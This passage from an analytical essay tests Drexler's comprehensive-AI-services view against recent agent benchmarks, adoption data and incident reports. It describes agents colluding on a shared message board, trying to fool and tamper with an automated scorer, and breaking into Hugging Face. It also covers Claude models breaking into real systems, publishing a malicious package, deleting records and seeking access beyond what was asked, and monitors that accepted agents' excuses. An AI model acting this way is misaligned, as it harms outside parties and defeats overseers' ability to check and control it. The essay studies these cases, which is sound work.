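Progress over time looks similar. SWE-bench's chronology lists 12.47 per cent for SWE-agent, an earlier program with more tools, in March 2024, and 65 per cent for mini-SWE-agent in July 2025. The second figure comes from SWE-bench Verified, a filtered set of 500 tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable. The simpler program still scored far higher, most likely because the models had improved. A later headline reads *Mini-SWE-agent scores up to 74% on SWE-bench*.

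These figures are now mainly of historical interest. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived the benchmark.

The SWE-bench developers also changed one line of mini-SWE-agent so that it picked GPT-5 or Sonnet 4 at random for each step. This hybrid solved 39 of the 50 tasks, more than either model alone. Alternating between the two models on the full set of 500 tasks also worked better than using either one alone. None of the other combinations did better than its best model alone.

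Both sides of the dispute can use this result. Models from two rival companies supplied the steps, each step was a bounded call to a service, and neither model carried out the whole task, which largely fits Drexler's view. But the result also supports Dai's 2019 worry that someone would combine services into an agent, since doing so here took only one line of code.

### Longer tasks and the training behind them

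METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how far agents have come since AutoGPT. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then fits a curve that relates an AI system's chance of success to how long each task took the people. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, not of the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

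The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In the simple model of compounding error, that improvement would require an agent to make about 1/27 as many unrepaired mistakes per hour of human work.

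METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model before testing it, so models and scaffolds changed together over this period and the series can't separate their contributions. Most of the growth probably came from the models, since METR found little difference between scaffolds when it compared them directly.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons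 extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own figures.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results probably explains much of the improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. The companies had explicitly targeted these fields, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch found no similar acceleration on a test that gave models no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Training models specifically to be agents is now common enough that the SWE-bench developers released a kit for it in May 2025.

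The effect may have been gradual. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, he found that the doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, without any very large jumps. METR's latest report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

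All of this evidence is indirect. A proper test would take two copies of one model, give one the extra training and run both in the same loop. But if the usual explanation is right, it changes what the later successes prove. AutoGPT was a wrapper around a model that had learned most of its ability by predicting text, and it could hardly ever finish a ten-step task. The programs that now finish a day's work are wrappers around models that developers have trained to act over many steps, so those models are partly agents even without the wrapper.

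That supports Gwern's argument that systems learn better by choosing actions more than it supports the claim that any service can become a good agent. It also poses a different problem for Drexler, because a company that wanted to sell only services could leave this training out but would probably lose much of the programming ability its customers pay for. Drexler could fairly reply that the training consists of bounded tasks, and that learning to finish them does not teach a model to pursue goals beyond them.

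### Open-ended goals and human direction

The tests can't settle that last point, because they also set bounded tasks. The agent has to find a number, buy a box or make a program pass its checks, and then it stops. An agent with a perfect score would still meet Drexler's definition of a service. The SWE-bench developers went somewhat further in November 2025 with CodeClash, which they describe as testing models as "goal (not task) oriented developers", but a programming benchmark is still far from an instruction to maximise a company's profits for as long as the company exists.

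Few tests compare agents with services that people direct, as the performance claim does. GAIA came close in 2023, but it used models that are now long out of date. METR's scaffold comparison involved no people, which METR suggests is one reason Claude Code and Codex did no better than simpler loops. Programmers mostly use these tools interactively and often check the work as it goes along. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by writing a short report and offering to do more, though there was no user to reply.

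In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave people eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Since people directed the work in both groups, this speed-up measures the gain from a better model but doesn't measure the value of human direction.

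Human direction is probably most useful where nobody can check success automatically. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For such work, Drexler's combination of AI advice and human choice still looks better than letting an agent work alone.

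## What deployed agents have done

Users can give a deployed agent any goal, not just the bounded tasks found in benchmarks. ChaosGPT did no harm in April 2023, but it shows that someone will give an agent a catastrophic goal once the software is free, even with no financial or competitive reason to do so. Drexler had expected a few people to do this. The incentive claim also covers everyone else, most of whom had more ordinary reasons to want an agent.

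### Who built agents, and how quickly

Programmers adopted agents early. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it and increasingly use it for work besides programming. Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent of sessions, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 per cent.

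OpenClaw is more like AutoGPT. It is a free program, started by one developer, that connects someone else's language model to the user's accounts. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025. Willison (2026) noted that less than three months later it had 600 contributors and 196,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks and so measure interest better than use. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes people using it to send emails, manage calendars and check in for flights, and one enthusiast kept it running on his own small server.

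Large companies soon followed. Microsoft's chief executive compared OpenClaw to a virus in February 2026, and by May the company was testing a product based on it. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw and that it can book travel or sell a car for its user. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that Muse had over 500,000 users and two million prompts in its first week. That is about four prompts per user, so many were probably just trying it out.

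All this strongly supports the incentive claim for agents in general. People wanted them, and companies copied one another to supply them. Regulation slowed their spread only in some places. In March 2026, the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw at state agencies and banks, while several local governments in China announced support for an industry around it.

But Drexler would have called nearly everything on these lists a service. An assistant that runs all day mostly handles a long series of short tasks, and none of these programs rewrites the model it runs on. The tasks can be loosely bounded, though. A student named Jack Luo connected his OpenClaw agent to some websites for AI agents, and later found that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches without being told to.

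### Which decisions people hand over

Drexler forecast that people would delegate fast tactical decisions to machines and keep strategic ones. Anthropic's data on Claude Code come closest to testing this. An AI classifier sorted decisions in about 400,000 sessions into planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions per user instruction. Experts delegated more than beginners, with twelve actions per instruction compared with five.

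The split is close to what Drexler predicted, although deciding what a program should do is very different from deciding nuclear strategy. The figures leave out use without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and where people presumably decide the least. They are also averaged over seven months, so they can't show whether the human share of planning is shrinking.

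Approval records show a similar split. Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running commands that might do damage. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans. Shah's 2019 defence of Drexler relied on people reading plans, and many users evidently read them.

People pay much less attention to single steps. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they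 were not working on their own projects, but human approval was still a weak safeguard in this study.

Many users had already stopped approving each step. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble.

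In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. AutoGPT's developers had warned users three years earlier against running it without approval, and now a leading company had made a version of that practice standard. Dai's 2019 example of a builder who removed human review to save time was hypothetical, but that kind of customer now seems fairly typical.

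Anthropic did, however, replace the human with a second system that can veto the first one's actions, which is closer to Drexler's design than to AutoGPT's. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy rather than treat it as an inevitable result of capability. That seems right, but Anthropic was choosing for customers who did not want to be interrupted.

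### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious evidence on the danger claim comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software through one specified flaw and return a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

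The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages, and about 1,200 agents eventually joined. They quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but the instructions ruled out such shortcuts. They inferred from ExploitGym's published paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so hundreds of them spent the next few days looking for ways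 to fool the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

The agents hoped that private data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them got working login details, and on 11 July the group broke into the company's servers and began to spread through its systems. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand. Most of the agents stopped abruptly early the next day, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

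METR had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined, and an agent could have several. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

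The agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and did not take part. None tried to alert a human, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so.

### Bounded tasks and unbounded behaviour

This case strongly supports critics of CAIS because every agent had a task with a definite end, a limited budget and an explicit rule about which methods were allowed. Drexler's argument that a system with a bounded goal would waste effort by seizing resources assumes that the system has something better to do. An agent with an impossible task could not succeed honestly and apparently gained nothing by leaving its budget unspent, so even a remote chance of learning something useful from Hugging Face was worth pursuing. Efficiency is a reason for an agent to hold back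 only if it loses something by continuing or can get credit for stopping.

Defenders can reply that the agents were still only overreaching to complete a task. The agents were working towards a passing score and showed no sign of a lasting ambition beyond it. Their attempts at deception fit this reading. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small trials, but their reasoning was nearly always about the automated scorer and very rarely about deceiving people. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly suggested that the system might just have been trying very hard to complete its task. The comment responds to a post republished from the blog Planned Obsolescence. The post itself gives the personal view of METR's Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation and calls the incident "a major warning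 shot".

The defenders' reading does not easily explain why some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents thought the scorer would fail them anyway, and an OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. Still, an agent that sacrifices its assignment to help a group nobody told it to join is not just overdoing the assignment.

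The incident also bears on Drexler's claim that developers can readily prevent collusion. OpenAI's test had almost none of the safeguards he recommends. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and most of the others were GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They had similar tasks and a common interest in cheating, and what they learned stayed on the message board after individual runs ended. No agent had the job of catching the others. The agent that refused to join might have stopped the attack if its job had been to report such behaviour and there had been someone to report it to.

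That defence is reasonable, but "readily" now looks too strong. OpenAI did intend to keep the agents apart. On 6 July, while repairing the system that agents had used to communicate, it wiped an earlier message board, as far as METR's account shows without knowing the board existed. The agents had a new one running within two days. Drexler thought collusion was easiest among a small number of actors, but this group had more than a thousand.

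Models that watch other models may also be less independent than his scheme requires. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the reviewed agent's point of view. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

Drexler's warning that coupled services might begin to behave like an agent describes the incident better than the wrapping objection does. The agents divided up the work themselves, and nobody at OpenAI had built them as a thousand-part hacking agent. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. The danger here came from coupling, which Drexler had left for further study and had no tested method of preventing.

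### Agents that acted alone

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts described a fictional target and said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The incidents involved no coordination, as each run used only one copy of Claude. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

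Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that the environment was a simulation. Researchers tested whether clearer signs that the systems were real would change its behaviour by adding them and rerunning the model from various points in the transcript. The model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, but weaker signs hardly changed its behaviour.

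At one stage, Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. This is a small case of instrumental convergence, since the model sought money in pursuit of a bounded goal, finding a flag. When it failed to get the money, it found a free email service instead. It sought what the next step required and did not start accumulating money. This is roughly how Drexler expected a task-focused system to behave, though the security company would still have had reason for concern.

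The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, then downloaded user data and deleted records. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but carried on in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task, and a service that can't stop is badly designed by Drexler's own standards.

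Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, but it found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This supports the defenders' view of the models' motives, but critics are still right about the consequences, because a model can damage a stranger's database without having a goal of its own. A configuration error can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

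Anthropic also tested several monitors on the transcripts. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught this kind of behaviour. One that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The critics and monitors Drexler proposes may therefore work better if they judge an agent's actions without relying on its explanations.

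### How common this is

Incidents are a biased sample because nobody investigates the runs in which nothing happens. Anthropic's first review, in July, covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three of the four incidents, which involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The rate must be higher among models that actually had access and a reason to misuse it, but nobody knows by how much. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. Yet when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

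These rates differ so much because the situations differ. In both companies' incidents, the developers had told the models to hack something and had removed the usual safeguards. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* treats the break-ins mainly as failures of containment, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the questions that matter most for predicting the next case, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published account.

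Ordinary use produces milder versions of the same thing. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for damage on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action of this severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Flagged sessions are unusual, so neither figure applies to sessions in general. In an internal case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and the automated check blocked it.
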